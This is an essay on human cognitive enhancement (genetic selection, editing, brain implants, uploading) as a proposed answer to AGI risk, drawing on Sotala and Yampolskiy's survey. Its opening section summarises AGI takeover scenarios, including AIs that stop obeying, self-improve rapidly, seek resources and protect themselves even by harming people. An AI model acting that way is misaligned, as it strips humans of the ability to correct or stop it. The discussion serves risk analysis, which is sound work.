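# Human Cognitive Enhancement as a Response to the Risks of AGI

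## What the proposal says and what it is meant to achieve

Human cognitive enhancement means raising people's mental abilities above their present level by biological or technical means. Since at least the 1960s, some writers have proposed it as a defence against artificial intelligence, reasoning that if machines are going to match or exceed human abilities, people should become more capable too. These writers fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones that are new to it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, define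 superintelligence more strictly, as AI that greatly surpasses people emotionally and practically as well as cognitively.

### Why AGI might be dangerous

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote the fullest survey of the early debate. MIRI published it in 2013 as an 82-page report. Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of the field in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a blog post announcing the report. The journal *Physica Scripta* published a revised version online in December 2014.

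*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how AGI could lead to disaster slowly or quickly. In the slow case, employers hand work to AGIs because AGIs do it better and more cheaply. People then hand over decisions as well, and after some decades they can no longer replace the machines, even if the machines have stopped obeying. In the fast case, AGIs become far more numerous or far more intelligent within a short time. When the software arrives, there may already be enough cheap computers to run thousands or millions of copies at once. AGIs may design faster hardware, which lets them think faster and design the next generation sooner. Or an AGI may work out how to make a smarter AGI, which then makes an even smarter one.

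Neither route requires malice. Extra resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so a system that cares nothing about people would still tend to acquire resources and protect itself, even if it had to harm people to do so. The natural remedy is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend and value. This is hard, partly because nobody has managed to write down what people value. A machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they want things that are easy to provide. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that aligning one AGI is not enough, because most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, have to be safe, or something has to stop the rest from doing serious harm.

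### What counts as enhancement

The proposed methods range from changing the biological brain to replacing it with a computer. Biological methods mainly change the genes that shape the brain. Brain-computer interfaces, the next step, are devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. Merging goes further and joins a brain so closely to an AI system that the two work as one mind. Uploading goes furthest by copying the information in a human brain to a computer, where the mind then runs.

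The boundaries between these kinds of enhancement are not sharp. An interface that carried enough information between brain and machine would amount to a merger, and a merger in which the machine did nearly all the thinking would be hard to tell from an upload. Some writers also define enhancement very broadly. *The case for radically enhancing humanity*, an essay that offers enhancement as one answer to the risk of human extinction, counts anything that augments the brain's core capacities.

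Enhancement began as a possible source of superhuman intelligence as well as a defence against it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described several routes to such intelligence. Two of them involved enhancing people, either through interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent or through biological improvement of the human intellect.

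### Two aims, two arguments

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the responses to AGI into external constraints on an AGI, constraints in its internal design, and measures society might take. Enhancement is one of the societal measures, along with doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, and giving up the technology. Unlike regulation, which tries to limit which AGIs people build, enhancement aims to change the people rather than the AGIs.

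In their section "Enhance human capabilities" they give it two aims, and they pass from one to the other in a couple of sentences, although the aims have very different requirements. One aim is a level playing field. Gains in AGI capability would not be a problem, they write, if humans could improve themselves to the same level. Spelled out, this is the keeping-pace argument:

1. AGI is dangerous because it would outmatch people, who could then neither correct it nor stop it.
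2. An AGI does not outmatch people whose abilities equal its own.
3. Enhancement can bring people to the level of AGI in time, and hold them there while AGI improves.
4. The enhanced people would use their position to protect what people value.
5. So enhancement can keep AGI under human control.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, where "level" has to mean more than cleverness. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AGIs could be dangerous without being smarter than any individual person, because they could copy themselves, coordinate closely and think faster. All else equal, a mind twice as fast as its rival wins any contest with a time limit. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists other abilities that enhanced people would have to match, including transferring skills directly from one mind to another and rewriting one's own algorithms.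 Raising a population's average IQ to 200 would not give it any of these abilities.

The fourth premise is more doubtful than it looks, because people have a long record of abusing power. Even if enhancement created a level playing field, the enhanced people might not side with everyone else.

The other aim is a more general ability to deal with hard problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy take it from the philosopher Philippe Verdoux, who suggests that enhancement could turn mysteries that people cannot now comprehend into problems they can work on, and who has the risks to humanity's survival particularly in mind. A problem can defeat people because it is the wrong kind of problem for a human mind, or just because it is too big, and better minds might help in either case. Applied to AGI, this becomes the competence argument:

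1. Whether the arrival of AGI goes well depends partly on hard problems that people must solve beforehand, such as how to align it and whether it is yet safe to build.
2. More able people would solve more of these problems, or solve them sooner.
3. Enhancement can make enough people more able while there is still time.
4. What they add to safety outweighs what they add to the speed of building AGI.
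5. So enhancement makes the arrival of AGI safer, even if AGI later surpasses everyone.

Enhancement could achieve its purpose even if enhanced people never match an AGI. Suppose that a laboratory is five years from finishing an AGI, and that its design has a flaw which no living researcher can see. A few hundred enhanced scientists, somewhat more able than the best of their predecessors, study the design and prove in the third year that no system of that type will keep the goals its makers give it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, has argued that safety research might show broad classes of AGI design to be fundamentally unsafe, and Sotala and Yampolskiy agree.) The laboratory drops the design, takes longer over another, and builds an AGI that respects human values. Within a month that AGI far surpasses the enhanced scientists at everything, but enhancement has still done its job,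 because the scientists only had to solve one problem before a deadline.

The example favors the argument because it assumes that the laboratory listens and that the scientists have chosen to work on safety. If they had taken jobs at the laboratory instead, they might have finished the flawed AGI in the second year, so the argument needs the fourth premise. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise worry that a greater capacity for solving problems also makes dangerous technologies easier to develop. They mention a possible remedy, which is to combine cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement, the use of technology to give people better motives.

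The competence argument could also weaken while the argument for matching AGI's power still held. If no mind, however capable, could solve alignment, the competence argument would support little beyond a decision not to build AGI, and matching AGI's power would be the only protection for people who built it anyway.

### Who proposed what

Nearly all the early proposals aim to help people keep pace with machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace one to C. Maxwell Cade, who speculated in a 1966 book that people might gradually merge with machines by replacing body parts with mechanical components. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, wrote in the late 1990s and later about turning people into cyborgs, and doubted that mind uploading would be much use.

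The roboticist Hans Moravec is the main early source for uploading. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) describes how a person might be uploaded in easy stages. First, the person controls a distant robot body through a harness that supplies all the senses. Then electronic links to the nerves replace the harness. When the brain begins to fail, electronics gradually replace it until every part is manufactured, while the person's thoughts and awareness continue. But Moravec compared a human mind in a world of computers to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. He thought it could compete with AIs native to that world only by giving up, piece by piece, whatever made it human.

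Peter Turney, a machine-learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council, made the most direct proposal for merging. In *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, Turney considers threats, built-in laws, legal limits on machine intelligence, reward and punishment, emotions and ethics as means of control, and finds problems with each. The last option is to link the machine directly to a human brain. If the link is strong enough, Turney argues, brain and computer are one entity and it makes no sense to ask which controls the other. Turney concedes that most people would probably find the result inhuman. A fused mind also still has goals, and fusion alone does not guarantee that they are the goals of the original person.

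The proposal reached newspapers in 2001, when several misreported that the physicist Stephen Hawking wanted people to alter their DNA to stay ahead of computers. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published his original remarks, in which he said nearly the opposite. Hawking said that genetic change is slow because one must wait about 18 years to see its effect, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would double twelve times, a gain of roughly four thousand times, before the first engineered child grew up. Hawking called it urgent to develop a direct connection between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence.

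The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already replied to the newspapers' version in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (Kurzweil, 2001). He dismissed genetic engineering as a way to keep up, arguing that a brain grown from DNA will always be slow compared with electronics. He recommended nanobots instead, microscopic robots that would enter the brain without surgery and communicate wirelessly with its neurons at many points. In Kurzweil's fuller scheme, as Sotala and Yampolskiy report it, people would start with brain-computer interfaces, move on to nanobots and finally upload their minds completely. He expected the link between brains and computers to keep pace with AI for only another couple of decades, to about the middle of this century. Moravec and Kurzweil did more than anyone to spread the idea of keeping pace, but neither thought people could do it for long and remain recognisably human.

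### How Sotala and Yampolskiy judged it

They judge enhancement more favourably in some places than in others. In the introduction they list five responses as the most promising in the medium term: regulation, "merging with machines", confining AGIs to closed environments, restricting AGIs to answering questions, and giving AGIs motives that make them easier to control. "Merging with machines" is their label for the whole section on enhancement, not just for hybrids of brain and computer, and in that section they rank uploading first among the methods.

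Uploading avoids many of the constraints that come with altering a physical brain. Researchers could record all of an upload's relevant activity in whatever detail they liked and change any part immediately, without slow and possibly dangerous surgery. An upload could also take full advantage of faster hardware, whereas a partly biological brain would be limited by the speed of its biological part. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a guide to the philosopher's 2014 book, reports that Bostrom ranks the options similarly. In his view, brain emulation (another name for uploading) can lead to full superintelligence, biological enhancement can perhaps lead to a weak form of it, and brain-computer interfaces probably cannot achieve even that.

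Sotala and Yampolskiy raise several doubts about their own ranking, including that AGI may arrive before uploads do and would probably outperform them eventually. They conclude only that uploading might still be a useful tool.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are again less enthusiastic in their conclusion. They still consider confinement, question-answering systems and controllable motives promising aids to safer AGI in the medium term, while regulation and human enhancement "could also help to somewhat reduce AGI risk". Uploading by itself is "probably not a sufficient solution", but they add that it could reduce AGIs' initial advantage and give people time to put other responses to work. This is the keeping-pace argument with a time limit, and it helps only if people use the time well. They suggest that if uploading came first, a trustworthy research team could run at many times normal speed and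 gain years to think about how to make AGI safe. This is a version of the competence argument based on speed rather than intelligence.

The forecasts they cited also put AGI twenty to one hundred years away. A "medium term" that long leaves time for a great deal of neuroscience. Because enhancement has to arrive before AGI, shorter forecasts weaken the case for it more than for most other responses.

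Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of the keeping-pace argument. He co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016 and presents implants as a way for people to keep up with AI by merging with it. Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of the competence argument, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence while people with enhanced intelligence work out how to align it.

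## How far biology could raise human intelligence

Natural selection has shaped the human brain for millions of years, so if a small change to its genes or chemistry made people much more intelligent and had no drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Yudkowsky stated this rule and named it Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. mariven's *What is Algernon’s Law?* quotes the original wording: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Some people extend the rule to every bodily enhancement, and some treat it only as a loose guideline.

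The words "simple" and "major" leave a lot of room for exceptions to the rule. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, recast it as a question about any proposed enhancement: why have people not already evolved it? They accept three kinds of answer. First, conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but is a small one now. Second, people want things evolution did not favour. A change that made people better at mathematics but led them to have fewer children would die out in nature, though many people might accept it. Third, engineers have tools and materials that evolution lacked.

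In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who writes as tsvibt, adds that people could select for intelligence much more strongly than nature did. Genetic methods mostly rely on this stronger selection. Thousands of common genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence by a tiny amount, too little for natural selection to sort them quickly. Gathering the favourable ones into one person is a complex change that evolution has never had the chance to make.

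### Drugs and training

Existing drugs fit Algernon's law fairly well. In pooled trials on healthy adults, methylphenidate (Ritalin) improves test performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1. A standard deviation, the usual measure of spread in a population, is 15 points on an IQ scale, so 0.2 would correspond to 3 IQ points. But these trials mostly measured memory and attention rather than IQ, and the benefit ends when the dose wears off. The drugs may also have hidden downsides. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that stimulants let people sleep less, and that sleep has poorly understood functions beyond saving energy.

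Training does little better, because people improve at the tasks they practise but not much at other tasks. According to *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought drugs were probably not very promising but expected modest gains from better nutrition. Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, brain training and good sleep as "weaksauce". They may help people perform at their best more often, but they do not raise the upper limit of people's ability.

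### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the one genetic method already in use. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. It then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which is a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score and, if the pregnancy fails, tries the next.

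The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

expected gain = k(n) × s

where k(n) is the expected score of the best of n embryos, in standard deviations above their average, and s is the spread of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. For ten embryos k is 1.54. It rises slowly after that, to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, because each new record is harder to beat.

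Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimate in 2014. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. The assumption is generous because, although siblings' IQs vary by at least that much, a clinic can select only on the variation it can predict from DNA.

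A real score's correlation with IQ is the square root of the share of variation it explains. Multiplying that correlation by 15 gives the spread of its predictions across the population, and dividing by √2 gives the spread among siblings, whose genetic variance is half that of unrelated people. A score that explains 12% of the variation has a correlation of 0.35 and a sibling spread of about 3.7 points, so selecting the best of ten embryos gains about 5.7 points. Shulman and Bostrom's sibling spread of 7.5 points would require a score that explained half the variation in IQ.

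Even 5.7 is too high, because scores are less accurate when comparing members of the same family. Variants that are common among well-off families can predict high test results without causing them. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, companies therefore need to check whether the sibling with the higher score does better, since their business is comparing genomes from one family.

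The strongest within-family results so far come from a commercial genetic score. Among unrelated people in UK Biobank, a large British research database, it explains 16.4% of the variation on a short reasoning test. Across 4,642 pairs of siblings, a difference of one standard deviation on the score is associated with a difference of 0.36 standard deviations on the test, compared with 0.41 among unrelated people. About 88% of the effect therefore remains within families, although another recent dataset showed a larger loss. The test has only 13 questions and measures ability poorly. Correcting for this raises the sibling figure to 0.46, which implies a spread of 4.8 IQ points among embryos and a gain of 7.4 points from selecting the highest-scoring of ten, compared with 5.8 points without the correction.

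| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (s = 7.5) | Score explaining 12%, before within-family loss (s = 3.7) | Best commercial score, within families (s = 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 15.7 |

The company keeps the score's formula secret, so outsiders cannot verify the 16.4% figure, but it ran the same tests on a score built from public data and found the same general pattern. The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly British volunteers whose data it was built on. Its effect is about two thirds as large among African American children.

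The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the industry, argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that better data will not increase the gains from selection much. A large study of siblings estimated that common variants can explain 14% of the variation in IQ within families. If so, even a perfect score based on common variants would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos, less than the 8 points by which one person's result typically changes between two tests a month apart. The commercial score has nearly reached that ceiling on raw test results. But Gusev's figure is not corrected for noisy tests and leaves out rare variants. Recent whole-genome work suggests that common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40% of the variation in cognitive ability. A perfect score built on all of them would gain 9 or 10 points.

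Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern's cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, puts the typical number at about five, and the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. With the best polygenic score of the time, selecting from ten embryos would gain 3 IQ points before such losses, but the patients could expect only 0.4 to 0.7. Polygenic scores have improved a great deal since then, but the supply of eggs has not increased.

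### Stronger genetic methods

Under the formula, making many more embryos or selecting more than once could increase the gain. Both depend on growing eggs and sperm in the laboratory from ordinary cells such as skin cells. With hundreds of eggs, a clinic could choose the best of several hundred embryos, and IVF losses would hardly matter because the fifth-best embryo would be nearly as good as the best. Gwern estimates a practical gain of one to two standard deviations, which is more than the table allows, since even a thousand embryos would bring only about one standard deviation with the best commercial score.

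Iterated embryo selection could raise intelligence much further. Laboratory staff would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos and choose again. Only the last generation would grow into children. Shulman and Bostrom expected each round to take six months or less, so several generations would fit into a few years. They estimated that choosing one embryo in ten would add less than 65 points over five rounds and less than 130 over ten. With the commercial score's smaller spread, five rounds would add at most 37 points. The method needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be only distantly related to the people raising them. The main technical obstacle, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice, but no child has been born this way.

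Chromosome selection would avoid most of the repetition. Each parent carries two copies of every chromosome and passes on a random mixture, so the good and bad chromosomes in an embryo largely cancel out. Embryo selection can only choose among these whole sets. A laboratory that could pick the better copy of every chromosome from each parent would make more than forty choices, each adding a small gain. If the chromosomes were equal in size, the total gain would be roughly five times the sibling spread, compared with 1.54 times for the best of ten embryos. That would be about 25 points with the commercial score, and Gwern's estimate is about 30. Nobody can do this yet because reading the DNA of a sperm or egg destroys the cell.

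Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that give rise to one, so that every cell of the resulting person carries the change. It could add variants that neither parent has. But a polygenic score mostly identifies stretches of DNA associated with high intelligence, often without identifying the exact letter responsible. Selection still works because the embryo inherits the whole stretch, but changing the wrong letter achieves nothing. Each correct edit also adds very little, and editing tools sometimes damage the DNA elsewhere. Gwern judged that the technique could not yet make more than a few different edits safely.

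Benson-Tilsen thinks some combination of these methods will work, and estimates the result from a score that explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. Such a score has a correlation with IQ of at least one third. If a laboratory produced a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score, the person's expected IQ would rise by a third of that, or 3.3 standard deviations, which is about 50 points. He believes one method could deliver this much selection for roughly $100,000 in a few months, if researchers learn to make cells in a dish divide the way egg and sperm precursors do.

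An average couple's child would then have an expected IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 already has. Gifted donors would raise the starting point, but a gain of 50 points would mainly make very able people more common. Benson-Tilsen wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he estimates one person in a trillion reaches, because he doubts that anyone less able can solve the problems AGI poses in time. If each standard deviation of selection raises IQ by a third of a standard deviation, reaching that level takes 21 standard deviations of selection rather than ten.

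To develop into a healthy baby, an embryo needs the right chemical marks on its DNA as well as a good genome. These marks help determine which genes are active, and sperm and eggs carry particular patterns of them that the embryo needs. A cell that has spent months in a dish, dividing and undergoing selection, has the wrong pattern. Benson-Tilsen calls restoring the right pattern the main bottleneck, and nobody fully understands what that pattern is or how to restore it. One possible workaround is to take chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or newly fertilised embryos, where the marks are already correct.

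All of these methods produce babies, who need some twenty years to become researchers. Editing the brain cells of living adults would avoid the wait, but Benson-Tilsen puts the "optimistic ceiling" for the gain at two or three standard deviations. By adulthood, many of the relevant genes have already had their effect and the brain has passed its best periods for learning. The editing tools would also have to reach a large share of the brain's cells without harming them, and no one has a way to do this. Even a gain of two standard deviations would be remarkable, since it would raise a scientist's IQ from 140 to 170.

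### Whether the effects keep adding up

Estimates of a 50- or 100-point gain in IQ assume that genetic effects add up, so that a thousand favourable variants help a thousand times as much as one. The evidence for this is good within the normal range, where additive models account for most of the genetic variation that researchers can measure. The models also do well with some extreme cases, such as Shawn Bradley, a basketball player 7 feet 6 inches tall whose polygenic score for height is correspondingly extreme. One evolutionary reason is that reproduction reshuffles variants in every generation, so the ones that spread tend to be those that help in almost any combination.

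In Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that breeders have shifted some plant and animal populations by as much as 30 standard deviations. Broiler chickens, for example, have grown more than four times larger since 1957. In people, a shift of 30 standard deviations would be 450 IQ points. Hsu suggests that a similar approach could even produce IQs above 1,000, although he acknowledges that it is not clear IQ scores mean anything in that range.

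Chicken breeding is weaker evidence than it seems for how far selection could raise human intelligence. Breeders raised and measured every generation, so they could see when a line had become lame or infertile and stop breeding from it. With repeated selection in a dish, nobody grows up between rounds, so a harmful combination of variants could build up unnoticed until the first children were several years old. The genetic score used for selection would also become less accurate, because each round of reshuffling separates the DNA markers it relies on from the variants that affect intelligence. Intelligence is also much harder to measure than body size, and no IQ test can reliably distinguish among the few most able people alive, let alone people more able than them.

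A gain of three or four standard deviations for a child of average parents is a reasonable extrapolation, because people at that level exist and are generally healthy. A gain of seven would put the child beyond nearly everyone who has ever lived, and applying the additive model that far is a guess.

### What companies offer and what the law allows

Parents can already buy embryo selection, the weakest of these methods. Orchid, an American company, screens embryos for the risk of diseases such as schizophrenia and Alzheimer's, while its competitors Herasight and Nucleus also predict intelligence. Some parents, many of them from the technology industry, pay up to $50,000 for services that include IQ screening, according to an August 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report cited by UC Davis's letters and science magazine. Most customers weigh predicted IQ against the risk of disease, according to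 *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight. This lowers the average gain in intelligence below the figures in the table.

US federal law does not restrict which traits parents may select for. According to Live Science (2026), clinics have no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before they use it, and companies face few consequences for misleading advertising. Britain lets clinics test embryos only for serious inherited conditions on an approved list.

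Editing embryos to make babies is illegal in most countries that have a policy on it. Since 2015, the United States Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he created the first gene-edited babies, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work towards embryo editing, with the stated aim of preventing disease rather than raising intelligence.

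Opinion may change faster than the law. In 2004 only 28% of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, but most Americans had also opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born.

### Safety and consent

The main safety worry is that variants which raise intelligence may also have other effects. Gusev stresses that geneticists understand these variants poorly. In one analysis of UK Biobank, variants associated with higher intelligence in children who inherited them tended to be associated with lower intelligence in children whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. The correlation was −0.59, and nobody has explained it convincingly. However, the company behind the commercial score checked it against 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores mostly went with better mental health, and not with more autistic traits. But it compared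 unrelated children, all within the normal range of scores.

Selecting among a couple's embryos can only produce a child they might have had anyway, so the added risk and the benefit are both small. Repeated selection and heavy editing would produce genomes unlike any that have existed, and the first children born with those genomes would be the test of their safety.

Those children could not consent to the test. Benson-Tilsen accepts the objection and replies that the same techniques could make a child exceptionally healthy and sane. That addresses the child's welfare more than consent. A better reply is that no child consents to its genes, and that parents already make risky choices on their children's behalf, such as having them late in life. This reply works well for embryo selection but less well for a child created because the world needs better AI researchers. Such a child bears the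 risk of an untried procedure mainly for other people's benefit, and may grow up with no interest in the job.

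## Whether joining brains to computers would let people keep pace with AGI

Brain-computer interfaces have two advantages over genetic methods for keeping pace with AI. Surgeons can implant them in adults, so nobody has to wait twenty years for a child to grow up. A person joined to a computer would also benefit whenever computers improved, while a genome is fixed at conception.

### The case for a faster link

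Elon Musk thinks the main obstacle is the slow connection between people and computers. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an interview from August 2024, he estimates that a person puts out less than one bit of information per second, averaged over a day. Speakers have to compress an idea into a few syllables and hope that listeners interpret it correctly. Musk says that for an AI able to communicate at trillions of bits per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to increase the amount of information the connection carries per second. Musk guesses that implants might reach a million bits per second within five years.

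In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk says that after humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into small habitats and zoos. He worries that this is "one possible outcome for us" and wants Neuralink to spread intelligence widely so that nobody has a monopoly on it.

Ray Kurzweil, who recommended nanobots in 2001, is now advising Subsense, a company with a similar idea. Subsense plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). The company is still experimenting on mice. Kurzweil told an audience at its headquarters that he ultimately wants to merge the smartphone with the brain.

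Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, has more money and a vaguer purpose. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the company's mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that it has raised $252 million. Another founder, Alex Blania, says there that a brain-computer interface matters as much as AGI itself because it would help people be more creative and understand more. He gives this as a reason to want an implant, without claiming that people with implants could control an AGI. Altman's own wish is modest. R&D World quotes him as wanting to think something and have ChatGPT respond, perhaps through a "read-only" device. Such a device would save typing, but the user would still have to read or hear the answer.

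### What implants do now

More than thirty people had taken part in Neuralink's trials by November 2026, according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). A robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain, and software translates the signals that accompany an intended movement into computer commands. The implant is still experimental, but that November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start a "pivotal" trial, whose results could support an application to sell the device. The trial will recruit people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them.

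Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink brain implant in January 2024. He moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, describes AI fused into his brain, which overstates what the device does. It replaces a mouse, but it does not help him choose his moves when he plays chess. Implants can also restore speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one patient used a speech implant independently every day for two years and was able to work full time.

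The links are still slow. Musk said in 2024 that Arbaugh had doubled the previous record for controlling a computer by thought with only 10 to 15% of his electrodes working, and that the second patient had about 400 working electrodes. Arbaugh's rate was below ten bits per second, so Musk's guess of a million bits per second by 2029 implies a more than 100,000-fold increase. The electrodes also cover very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by a company working on a rival device, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to steer a cursor, but thoughts involve the whole brain.

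The studies on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people who are paralysed, cannot speak or cannot see. None tests whether an implant makes a healthy person think better. Musk calls it sensible to start with these patients, and would consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients have used them for years at minimal risk. The trials show that people can live and work with a device in their brains, which any enhancement by implant would require. But the patients are regaining abilities that healthy people already have, so the trials are not evidence of enhancement.

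### Whether bandwidth is what people lack

Healthy people also have more to lose from brain surgery. In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline among the dangers. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory for words. Only a very large benefit would justify such risks, and Bostrom thinks people could get most of the possible benefits from ordinary computer use. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, ten times the rate Musk hopes for, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to interpreting them.

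Bostrom's deeper objection is that thinking speed limits people more than bandwidth does. Extra data does not help people think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improve, and those parts make up nearly the whole brain. A device that did all their work would be an AGI, which would work just as well outside the skull.

New methods may weaken the objection about surgery. Merge Labs wants to read brain activity with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, while electrodes reach only a few millimetres. It also wants to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect. The device might first sit on the membrane around the brain and later outside the head. But Core Memory notes that no existing gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough, and Blania expects the work to take many years.

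Musk could also answer that the eye only handles input, while his complaint is mainly about output. That is fair, but faster output only helps people who already have something to express. A mathematician who spends a month finding a proof and an afternoon writing it up would save, at most, the afternoon. Musk partly concedes this in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, where he says that having to compress an idea forces people to work out what matters in it, and that a faster link would probably make them more verbose.

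Benson-Tilsen reaches a conclusion close to Bostrom's with a different argument. Nobody knows how to write a program that transforms brain signals to help the brain solve hard problems. He would rather connect distant regions of one brain to each other and let the neurons learn to use the new connections. Long-range fibres take up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication within the brain matters a great deal to intelligence. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Surgeons cannot reach that number just by adding electrodes, because current ones kill more neurons than they record.

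Linking two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, and Benson-Tilsen expects that to be feasible soon. He is unsure whether a linked pair would be much better at hard philosophical problems than two people talking.

### If the devices worked

Even if anyone could have a safe link with as much bandwidth as they like, AGIs could still outnumber the people who have one. Equal abilities may let one person keep pace with one AGI, but operators can copy an AGI as often as their computers allow, whereas every human-computer hybrid needs its own human brain. If ten thousand people have implants and a data centre runs a million copies of an AGI, the copies outnumber the hybrids by a hundred to one.

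The argument also requires people to match AGI and keep up as it improves. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) argues that enhancing biological brains could not achieve this, because the ultimate limits of machine hardware are far higher than those of any cortex. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles in that time. This counts against both genetic methods and Benson-Tilsen's extra wiring, but not directly against a hybrid, whose machine part could improve as fast as any other machine.

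Sotala and Yampolskiy report the view of Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, that merging brains with computers would be pointless. He thinks the electronic part would have so much more processing power than the biological part that the combined mind would hardly differ from a pure AGI. If the two parts started out equal and the electronic part doubled in capacity every year, the biological part would supply about a thousandth of the total after ten years.

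AI has recently progressed faster than brain-computer interfaces. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first patient to about its thirtieth.

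A brain that contributes little can still slow everything down. Sotala and Yampolskiy make this point about partly biological minds in general, and a formula that engineers use for computers with one slow component shows how large the effect is. If a share b of the steps in a task must pass through the brain at its usual speed, and a machine does the rest m times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/m)

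If the brain does a tenth of the steps in a task and a machine does the rest 1,000 times faster than the brain would, the whole task goes 9.9 times faster. The machine is then idle about 99% of the time while the brain does its steps.

| Share of steps in the brain | Speed-up, machine 1,000 times faster | Speed-up, machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One tenth | 9.9 | 10 |
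| One hundredth | 91 | 100 |
| One thousandth | 500 | 999 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

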